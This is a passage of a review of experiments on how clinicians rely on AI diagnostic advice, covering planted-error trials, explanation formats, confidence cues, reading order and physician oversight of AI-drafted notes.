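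False prompts had no such effect. On the 14 cases where the AI wrongly marked something, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The product shows a suspicion score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. One normal mammogram had three marks, none scoring above 35%. Six of the ten readers reported a false finding on it without the AI, and two did with it.

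A cancer the software leaves unmarked therefore seems more dangerous than a false mark, at least for experienced readers who can inspect the marked spot. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes the same pattern in a study of earlier computer aids for mammography, in which doctors who were unsure about a mammogram took the absence of a prompt as a reason not to call the woman back. Chen's team suggests that manufacturers focus on reducing missed cancers, though without adding prompts, because readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none.

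### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

Radiologists in these studies could not avoid seeing the AI's output. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when doctors can choose whether to look and have already learned that the AI makes mistakes. Their randomised trial ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025 with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), is dated about three weeks before recruitment began and already lists automation bias as the outcome to measure.

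Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, as well as their usual reference sources. For 22 physicians, the recommendations contained no errors. For the other 22, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

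Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a raw difference of 11.6 percentage points. The trial's main result is the adjusted difference from its statistical model, 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). On the leading diagnosis alone, the groups were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

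These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because the advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If the whole difference arose in those three, the loss there was about 28 points. Some doctors also never read the advice. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the loss among those who consulted it was about 40 points. Both figures are rough estimates from a small trial, and they assume that an error in one case did not make doctors doubt sound advice in another.

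The control group also had ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference again combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of useful advice. Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that over-reliance persisted after training, but not whether training reduced it.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 with 72 AI-trained physicians and again put errors into three of six cases. Both groups received the errors because the trial was testing a warning display, which raised scores by 7.6 points. A better model improves the sound advice and perhaps makes it more persuasive, but it does not make the errors rarer, because the researchers write them.

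### Right and wrong advice on wounds

In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) recruited 223 physicians and nurses, far more than the experiments above. Participants judged from photographs whether the skin at the edge of a chronic wound showed maceration (softening caused by moisture), first without AI and then with recommendations that were right for some images and wrong for others. They made 1,338 decisions.

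The odds of a correct decision were ten times higher with a right recommendation than with a wrong one (an odds ratio of 10). For example, if half of the decisions were correct with wrong advice (odds of 1 to 1), 91% would be correct with right advice (10 to 1). No characteristic of the clinicians had as large an effect. The odds ratio was 2.44 for high scores in the first round, 1.89 for longer work experience and 1.40 for a relevant qualification, while trust in AI had no significant effect.

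Compared with the unaided round, the AI made no clear difference overall, because the gains from right advice and the losses from wrong advice roughly cancelled out. That result depends heavily on how much of the advice was wrong. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues ran a very similar experiment with 210 participants, reported in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*. They made half of the recommendations wrong and did not warn participants that this could happen. An AI that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than chance, so there is no reason to expect it to help. The two papers come from the same group and may share participants, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

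In the earlier paper, participants agreed with wrong recommendations about 39% of the time. Those who thought the system effective, efficient and useful were more likely to agree. This doesn't prove that the system influenced them either, because some would have misjudged the same wound without help, and the researchers counted "not sure" as half an agreement.

### When the errors are the model's own

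In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed physicians an AI's own answers, without planting errors. They built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before answering and cites the passages it used. For the experiment, it ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a hospital could install on its own computers. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, saw CORA's answers and sources, and could then change their own answers.

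Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right answers into wrong ones. The paper's counts are detailed enough to fill in a real version of the earlier 100-case table, with 736 decisions:

| | Physician right at first | Physician wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 473 | 171 |
| CORA wrong | 48 | 44 |

The physicians accepted 110 of the 171 useful corrections (*a* = 64.3%) and kept 31 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted (*s* = 64.6%). CORA alone was right on 644 decisions, or 87.5%, about five points better than the physicians with its help. They correctly overruled it 31 times but did not adopt 61 of its right answers.

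In this experiment, physicians lost more right answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance. They missed 61 corrections from CORA and gave up 17 right answers after it contradicted them. (The other six reversals happened even though CORA agreed with the physician's first answer.) For a hospital deciding whether to introduce such a tool, however, each case of over-reliance is worse, because abandoning a right diagnosis leaves the patient worse off than before the tool arrived, while ignoring a good correction does not.

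Physicians abandoned their answers mostly when they thought a cited source supported CORA's wrong answer. They did so in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 where they saw no support. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the overall improvement may come from a second look at the question.

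Planted-error studies also show under-reliance, although researchers designed them to detect over-reliance. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, radiologists chose a different category about one time in five even when the AI suggested the correct one. Some of that may be ordinary disagreement over neighbouring categories. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment.

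Other experiments that record a first opinion also find smaller losses than one might expect from the mammography figures. In *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues measured how often wrong advice overturned an initially correct evaluation of a tissue image, and found a rate of 7%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and rose by 13.4 when it was right. These losses don't include the improvement that correct advice would have brought. People may also be more reluctant to change an answer they have just given, so a workflow that shows the AI's output first could produce larger losses.

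### What experience protects against

In most of these experiments, clinicians who were better at the task followed wrong advice less often. The very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by 37 points, compared with 60 for the inexperienced. Among the X-ray readers, wrong feedback lowered students' scores by 9.6 points, twice the loss for all participants. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT News) describes a skin disease study in which non-experts deferred to a language model's wrong advice while clinicians caught its errors.

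Skill at the particular task seems to affect agreement with wrong advice more than age does. In the wound study with 210 participants, people with certified wound-care training agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for those without it. Participants who scored better in the unaided round also tended to agree less, but age made no difference. Physicians agreed slightly less often than nurses. The effect of skill may be because clinicians who can recognise maceration themselves have something besides the recommendation to judge by.

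The clinicians who most need an AI tool are often the least able to catch its mistakes. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* makes this point about junior doctors, who gained the most from AI in one study of chest images and were the most susceptible to wrong suggestions in the Cologne mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. A hospital that gives a tool to night-shift trainees because they have no specialist to ask can expect both the largest benefit and the largest risk.

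Experience still protects only partly against wrong advice. The very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms for which the AI suggested a wrong one. Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion as strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians, so a senior clinician may keep more of her right answers but also reject more of the AI's useful corrections.

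### From the experiment to the clinic

Wrong advice made up 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography experiment and half in the Pakistani trial. Good tools are wrong less often, so these studies overstate the total harm to expect in a clinic. If the very experienced radiologists remained as accurate as they were in the experiment, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong, they would get 71% of mammograms right with a system that errs 30% of the time and 80% with one that errs 5% of the time.

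But the high error rate in these experiments probably makes each error look less dangerous than it is. A participant who notices two absurd recommendations in half an hour has much more reason to check the next one than a radiologist whose software has been right for three months, and earlier research on automation complacency suggests that the radiologist will look less carefully. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment are a weak substitute for months of reliable performance, and none of these experiments lasted long enough for habits to form.

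Experiments that use written cases or single images may exaggerate over-reliance, because participants cannot re-examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, each of which could expose an error on a ward. Written cases may also understate it, because they usually give the doctor the relevant facts in a few paragraphs, including those that contradict the AI. In a real consultation, the doctor has to think to ask for them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment with live spoken consultations, notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from static text or structured tasks.

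Nobody is harmed when a participant is wrong, which probably also exaggerates the effect. People check more when an error matters, and Dratsch told the RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published his study, that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. But participants also know they are being studied, which may make them more careful than in routine work.

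Experiments run in quiet conditions may underestimate over-reliance. Kücking and colleagues deliberately removed workload, time pressure and competing tasks, which they list as possible causes of automation bias. The direct evidence is mixed. When Rosbach and colleagues put participants under time pressure, they did not abandon correct evaluations for wrong advice more often, but they relied more heavily on that advice and performed worse.

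The simulated systems could bias the results in either direction. Participants have no experience with a made-up AI, so they may trust it less than a product their hospital has approved, or more than one that has frustrated them in regular use. The planted errors may also differ from real ones. A researcher can give a plainly wrong diagnosis for a clear case, where an attentive doctor will catch it, whereas a working system's mistakes tend to fall on ambiguous cases. Doctors will catch fewer of those mistakes, but they would also have misdiagnosed more of those cases without the AI.

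The experiments establish that wrong advice misleads clinicians, including experienced ones, but so many distortions push their results in different directions that they cannot show how often this would happen in a particular hospital. Sánchez similarly concludes that single or design-limited studies have not established how large or lasting the harm is. There is less evidence from real care, and it is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. That suggests the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, though the comparison could easily miss an occasional error that a doctor had adopted.

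Heart-tracing machines have long printed a suggested diagnosis. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of tracings that the computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

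## Experiments on making clinicians' review more effective

Requiring clinicians to review every AI output doesn't ensure that they catch errors. Researchers have tried adding explanations to the AI's answers, marking doubtful answers, and changing when clinicians see the answers. They have also measured how well doctors correct AI-drafted notes and messages.

An effective intervention has to help clinicians distinguish right AI advice from wrong advice. A clinician who only becomes more suspicious may keep more of her own right answers, but she can do worse overall if she also rejects more of the AI's useful corrections, as in the example of 100 cases. A good experiment therefore includes both right and wrong advice.

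### Explanations

The usual argument for showing doctors an AI's reasons is that they can then notice when those reasons are bad. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and a CT or MRI image, and typed the diagnosis in free text. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the output.

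| Format | GPT-4's diagnoses that were right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. It may have helped compared with the list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the single answer, which came with almost no explanation. Catching more errors therefore can't account for much of the 7-point advantage over the single answer.

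Part of that advantage came from the model, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. However, this excluded the cases where the format could matter most, and a regression on all the cases, adjusted for whether the model was right, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The experiment supports asking a model for its reasoning but gives little evidence that reading the reasoning helps doctors check the model's answers.

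The list of five diagnoses was the least effective format for helping radiologists resist a wrong diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. The comparison is inexact because GPT-4 was wrong on seven cases in the list format, five with the single answer and four with step-by-step reasoning. Some of the wrong diagnoses on the list may have been more convincing.

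Radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. In the step-by-step group, they accepted correct diagnoses 91% of the time when the reasoning was also correct and 94% when it was faulty. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the image, which is a good reason to accept it, but in that case they weren't checking the explanation.

An older experiment, with image models instead of language models, showed that clinicians can overlook an explanation that plainly reveals an error. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models. According to MDedge, a medical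 news site, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

Clinicians were 4.4 points more accurate than their unaided baseline when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm, even though they clearly marked irrelevant features. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80, which is not a sign of any of the three conditions. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations as a protection against biased AI before anyone had shown that they worked.

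An explanation helps a clinician check an answer when it directs her to evidence she can judge for herself. If it identifies a fracture in a particular rib, she can look at that rib, but an explanation that the overall pattern favours pneumonia gives her nothing new to examine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI output when it is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment had sources they could check, but they still gave up right answers, mostly when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer.

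The reasoning a language model prints may not reflect how it reached its answer, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor can still treat that reasoning as an argument about the patient and check each claim against the scan, but finding no fault in it doesn't show that the model is reliable.

### Warnings about doubtful answers

A confidence signal shows the clinician which answers need a closer look, whereas an explanation leaves her to work that out. Qazi and colleagues tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors.

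Doctors in the treatment group saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), meant to give them realistic expectations. The second was a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, which the researchers derived from the average of three language models from different families. The control group saw the same recommendations without either cue.

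The treatment group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be barely noticeable or nearly twice the estimate. The score covers all six cases, so if the whole gain came from the three with flawed recommendations, it averaged about 15 points in those cases. But the cues may also have helped in the cases with sound recommendations, by encouraging doctors to accept advice they would otherwise have doubted.

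The trial had no group with error-free recommendations, so it can't show how much of the harm from wrong advice the cues prevented. The 7.6 points aren't directly comparable with the 14 points lost in the same team's first trial, because that trial used an older model and different cases of flawed advice. Doctors saw both cues or neither, so the benefit could have come mainly from the colour, which requires running three more models on every case, or from the benchmark figure, which takes almost no extra work to display.

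How well the signal would work in a hospital depends on whether the rating models detect the errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and that the light is red for 8 of those and for 9 of the 90 right ones. The other 83 have a green light, and only 2 of them are wrong. If the rating models instead tend to make the same mistakes as the first model, the light might be red for only 3 of the 10 wrong recommendations, and still for 9 of the right ones. Then 7 of the 88 green ones are wrong, and the doctor has less reason to check them than if there were no light.

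Planted errors probably make the signal look better than it is. Researchers insert them into advice the model would otherwise have got right, so other models have a good chance of detecting them. But when ChatGPT makes its own mistake, a model trained on much the same text may well make the same one.

A doctor could also improve her score without reviewing anything, by accepting the recommendations rated green and ignoring those rated red. She would then be relying on both the rating models and ChatGPT. That might be sensible if someone had measured how often the ratings are wrong for the hospital's own patients, but it wouldn't be the independent human check that the hospital may believe it has.

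### Who reads first

A hospital can also change when the clinician sees the AI's answer. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes three ways to read medical images with AI. When the AI is the second reader, the radiologist reads the images alone, then again with the AI's results. When the AI is a concurrent reader, she sees its results as she reads. When the AI is the first reader, it picks out suspicious findings and she bases her diagnosis on those.

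A clinician who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's can compare the two, which ought to protect her from anchoring (giving too much weight to the first answer she sees). *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared early and late access to the AI in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, nearly all of them specialists in internal medicine. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. One group could consult it from the start. The other group answered using ordinary references, pasted their answers into the system, and received its opinion with a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed, then kept or revised their answers.

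Doctors scored 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when the AI answered first. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient. The AI alone averaged 87%.

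AI-first doctors took an average of 10 minutes 31 seconds per case, and those who answered first took 11 minutes 28 seconds, a difference that also wasn't significant. When the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the answer-first average rose to 12 minutes 3 seconds and the difference became significant. Forming an opinion first therefore seems to add about a minute and a half per case when doctors actually do it.

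These results do not show that AI-first doctors were better at reviewing. The AI was considerably more accurate than the doctors, so those who saw its answer first could score higher by accepting it more often, even if they caught fewer of its mistakes. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and they suspect that doctors who saw the AI's answer first anchored on it. With a weaker AI, seeing its answer first could lower doctors' scores.

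Letting doctors answer first makes it possible to record what the AI changed. After they used the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

The AI also anchored on the doctors' diagnoses. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them. When it hadn't, its list contained all three diagnoses of a doctor who had worked on the same case only 3% of the time. A doctor who enters her diagnosis and gets it back may think a second reader has confirmed it. For the two opinions to be independent, the software would have to produce its answer before receiving hers and show it only after she has committed to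 her own.

Showing clinicians the AI's output after their own first reading doesn't guarantee that they review the image carefully again, either. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some who changed their rating said that the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and others said that they trusted it more than their first judgment. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Changes prompted by an overlooked finding come from looking at the image again, while changes based on trust may come only from the AI's agreement or disagreement.

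Radiologists may be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. Many breast screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used mammograms from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer, and gave four radiologists a first opinion from either an AI or another radiologist. The four radiologists' odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI.

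That did not improve the final decisions. The AI wrongly flagged more healthy breasts than the human first readers did, and the second readers, though more critical when the AI read first, didn't remove enough of those flags to make up for it. At the cancer rate of ordinary screening, 20.8% of women would have been recalled for more tests when the AI read first, compared with 16.8% when a radiologist did.

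Hospitals have a legal reason to care about the order as well, because it can affect how jurors judge a radiologist who misses something.

### Correcting what an AI has written

Checking a whole note is harder than accepting or rejecting a single diagnosis, because the reviewer has to look for mistakes in every sentence and for omissions. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) studied this task with g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text message. A separate program screens g-AMIE's messages so that it doesn't give the patient a diagnosis or treatment advice. After the interview, g-AMIE drafts a message to the patient and a clinical note with a diagnosis and a plan. A primary care doctor later reads the drafts alongside the transcript, makes any edits, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up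 consultation. The researchers call this asynchronous oversight because the doctor doesn't have to be present for the interview.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions and wrote their own drafts. The 20 overseeing doctors, who had a median of 12 years' experience, didn't know whether a person or the AI had written each draft.

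The overseers approved the patient message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of g-AMIE's scenarios. They did review the drafts critically, judging on average that about 40% of a note's sections needed edits that were probably clinically relevant. But independent physicians who compared the versions found that editing improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The overseers improved 12 of the early-career doctors' drafts and 10 of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

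One reason is that g-AMIE's drafts were better to begin with. Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the other group, so overseers had fewer errors to correct and more correct diagnoses that their edits could make wrong. Still, about 11 of g-AMIE's 60 leading diagnoses were wrong. Independent physicians approved of the overseer's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's scenarios, and they most often complained that the overseer hadn't edited the note appropriately.

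Overseers could not see some problems in the transcript. g-AMIE covered only 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important to ask about, though it covered more than either human group did. If nobody has asked a patient with back pain about numbness, the transcript contains nothing about it, so the doctor would have to realise that the question was missing and contact the patient.

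Overseers also often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting its justification for the diagnosis. They may have read the justification and decided it didn't belong in the record, but the deletions suggest that designers can't assume doctors want a longer explanation.

Overseeing g-AMIE took about 60% of the time that doctors had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than overseeing the human drafts, probably because g-AMIE wrote more. Vedadi and colleagues warn that their set-up doesn't match existing practice and probably understates what clinicians can do.

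Short drafts don't help doctors correct errors that are easy to miss. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and planted errors in four of the replies. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors edited the drafts as if they were going to send them, and the researchers checked whether the errors were gone. The clinical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. If that range applies to each of the four replies, the average doctor corrected only about one.

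These doctors were answering invented patients. A doctor who knows the patient may recognise at once that a draft mentions the wrong medicine.

Careful checking may use up the time that drafts are supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers compared AI-drafted replies with replies from health professionals and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the message themselves. A department that expects doctors to answer more messages because they have drafts is therefore relying on them to check the drafts less thoroughly.

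### How far the evidence goes

The remedies that seem most promising give clinicians something to compare with the AI's answer, such as a location on the scan, a rating from other models or an opinion they formed beforehand. Clinicians still need the skill to make that comparison. The overseers of g-AMIE had the full transcript and years of experience, but they worsened more diagnoses than they improved.

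Several of these results rest on one experiment each. Only the trial with 72 physicians has tested a benchmark figure combined with a traffic light, only Spitzer and colleagues have compared these three explanation formats among radiologists, and only one simulation has tested oversight of g-AMIE. The finding about planted errors in patient messages comes from 20 doctors in one hospital system. Explanations in general have been studied for longer, with mixed results. In their comparison of reading orders, Everett and colleagues measured accuracy and time but not how many of the AI's errors doctors caught in each order, which a hospital would need to know to choose one.

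All of these experiments used simulated or past cases, and none followed the same clinicians through months of routine use. A traffic light that helps on the first six cases could become as easy to ignore as any other alert, especially if most of its red lights are false alarms. Reading first could also become a formality if hurried radiologists learn to enter a quick guess just to see the software's answer.

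## Experiments on diagnosing and choosing treatment together with AI

When a clinician and an AI diagnose together, researchers can compare their accuracy with that of the clinician alone or the AI alone. Only the comparison with the AI alone shows whether the clinician's involvement makes the diagnosis more accurate. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the clinician got 80 right alone and 85 with the AI's help, but the AI got 90 right alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that only the comparison with unaided clinicians matters for practice, because hospitals use these systems to support doctors. This argument is right for a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool, but not for judging what the clinician contributes.

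### Language models and written cases

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of the physicians could use the usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

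The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 may have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without AI (2 to 30). Sánchez gives its median score as 92%, so physicians with access to GPT-4 scored far below the model when the researchers prompted it. Goh and colleagues concluded that access alone was not enough, and that collaboration would need better technology and better-trained doctors.

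The same group found a clearer benefit in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which tested management, meaning the choice of tests and treatments. The best choice can depend on the patient. For a 2 cm lump found by chance in the upper lung, an immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to return, while repeat scans may suit one with a limited life expectancy. Experts therefore wrote scoring lists that gave points for every reasonable answer. The lists covered more than anyone would normally write, so a low percentage did not mean poor care.

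The 92 physicians in this trial averaged 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The model alone did an estimated 0.9 points better than the physicians with GPT-4, but the interval runs from 9 points better to 7 points worse.

Some of the physicians' improvement may come from the scoring. Wrong answers lost no points, so a physician who copied five extra suggestions from GPT-4, two of them bad, could raise their score but not lower it. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh and colleagues suggest that using the model made them pause and consider the patient's circumstances, but the trial had no group that took the extra time without AI.

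In the management trial, GPT-4 improved scores on diagnostic questions by 12.1 points, about twice the improvement on management questions, so it would be wrong to conclude that it helps with treatment but not with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, suggests that the two trials' results may have differed because of their tasks, the information available, the scoring or how physicians interacted with the model.

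The trial that compared AI-first with answer-first doctors reused the cases and scoring of the 2024 diagnostic trial, but this time both groups scored clearly above the 75% that doctors reached without AI. In the journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues attribute the improvement to how they had tailored GPT-4 for collaboration. They note that unaided doctors and the AI alone each scored about the same as they had in the earlier trial.

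That comparison between trials was not randomised. A third of the earlier participants were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% here, and a member of the research team showed each group how to paste the whole case into the system. Prior experience with generative AI or this demonstration could account for some of the difference.

The 75% is also a fairer baseline for the AI-first doctors than for the answer-first doctors. It comes from the answer-first doctors before they consulted the AI. Doctors were randomly assigned to the two groups, so comparing the AI-first doctors with this baseline is fair. But for the answer-first doctors, the comparison is between their own answers before and after using the AI, and some would have improved their answers on a second look without it. In both groups, the AI helped mainly by reducing the number of very low scores.

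Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 42 orthopaedic physicians to diagnose 40 rare diseases from short descriptions. Later that day, the physicians diagnosed the same cases again after seeing a model's leading diagnosis and five alternatives. The model was right in 36 of the 40.

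| Experiment | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Li and colleagues, mid-career physicians | 42% | 69% | 90% |
| Li and colleagues, senior physicians | 59% | 83% | 90% |

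Clinicians with AI did clearly better than unaided clinicians in every row except the first, although Li and colleagues had no group that repeated the cases without AI. Clinicians with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any row. As models improve, clinicians using AI should more easily outperform unaided clinicians but find it harder to outperform the AI alone.

### A copilot that follows the consultation

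In those trials, somebody had already collected the facts and written them down. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested AI while doctors were still questioning the patient. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A language model played each patient from a script. It answered only what the doctor asked and gave the results of simple examinations on request, but not of scans or laboratory tests.

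A computer randomly assigned each consultation to take place with or without the copilot. The copilot transcribed the conversation, displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses with short reasons, and suggested questions and examinations. It used GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model, and searched more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. It received the conversation but not the script, so the information it had depended on what the doctor asked. One of the study's three authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

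After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. Three other family doctors judged whether the diagnoses were correct, without knowing whether the copilot had been visible. The list included a correct diagnosis in 78 of 120 consultations without the copilot (65%) and 105 of 140 with it (75%). After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6).

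The copilot's benefit was less certain for the diagnosis that doctors put first. That diagnosis was correct in an adjusted 47.8% of consultations without the copilot and 57.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Getting the right diagnosis onto the list is still useful, because doctors use the list to decide which tests to order next.

The benefit would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic than in the trial, because the researchers chose difficult cases and did not let doctors consult references or colleagues in either condition. Consultations with the copilot took an average of 35 seconds (about 11%) longer.

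The copilot produced suggestions even when doctors could not see them, so the researchers could compare doctors with the AI alone. Doctors' accuracy did not differ significantly from the AI's, with or without its help. With help, their odds of being right were 1.24 times the AI's, but the interval was 0.45 to 3.44, so either could be considerably better. The AI was also not fully alone, because all its information came from the doctors' questioning.

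The hidden suggestions also make the study unusually informative about over-reliance. They show how often doctors make the AI's mistake without having seen it:

| The copilot's main suggestion | Doctors' first diagnosis matched it when hidden | Doctors' first diagnosis matched it when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

When the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis, doctors gave that diagnosis 57% of the time if they saw the suggestion and 40% of the time if it was hidden, so showing it added about 17 percentage points. A study without hidden suggestions might have reported the full 57% as the rate at which doctors followed wrong advice. The increase is uncertain, with an adjusted interval from −2.7 to 36.8 points, so it suggests over-reliance but does not prove it.

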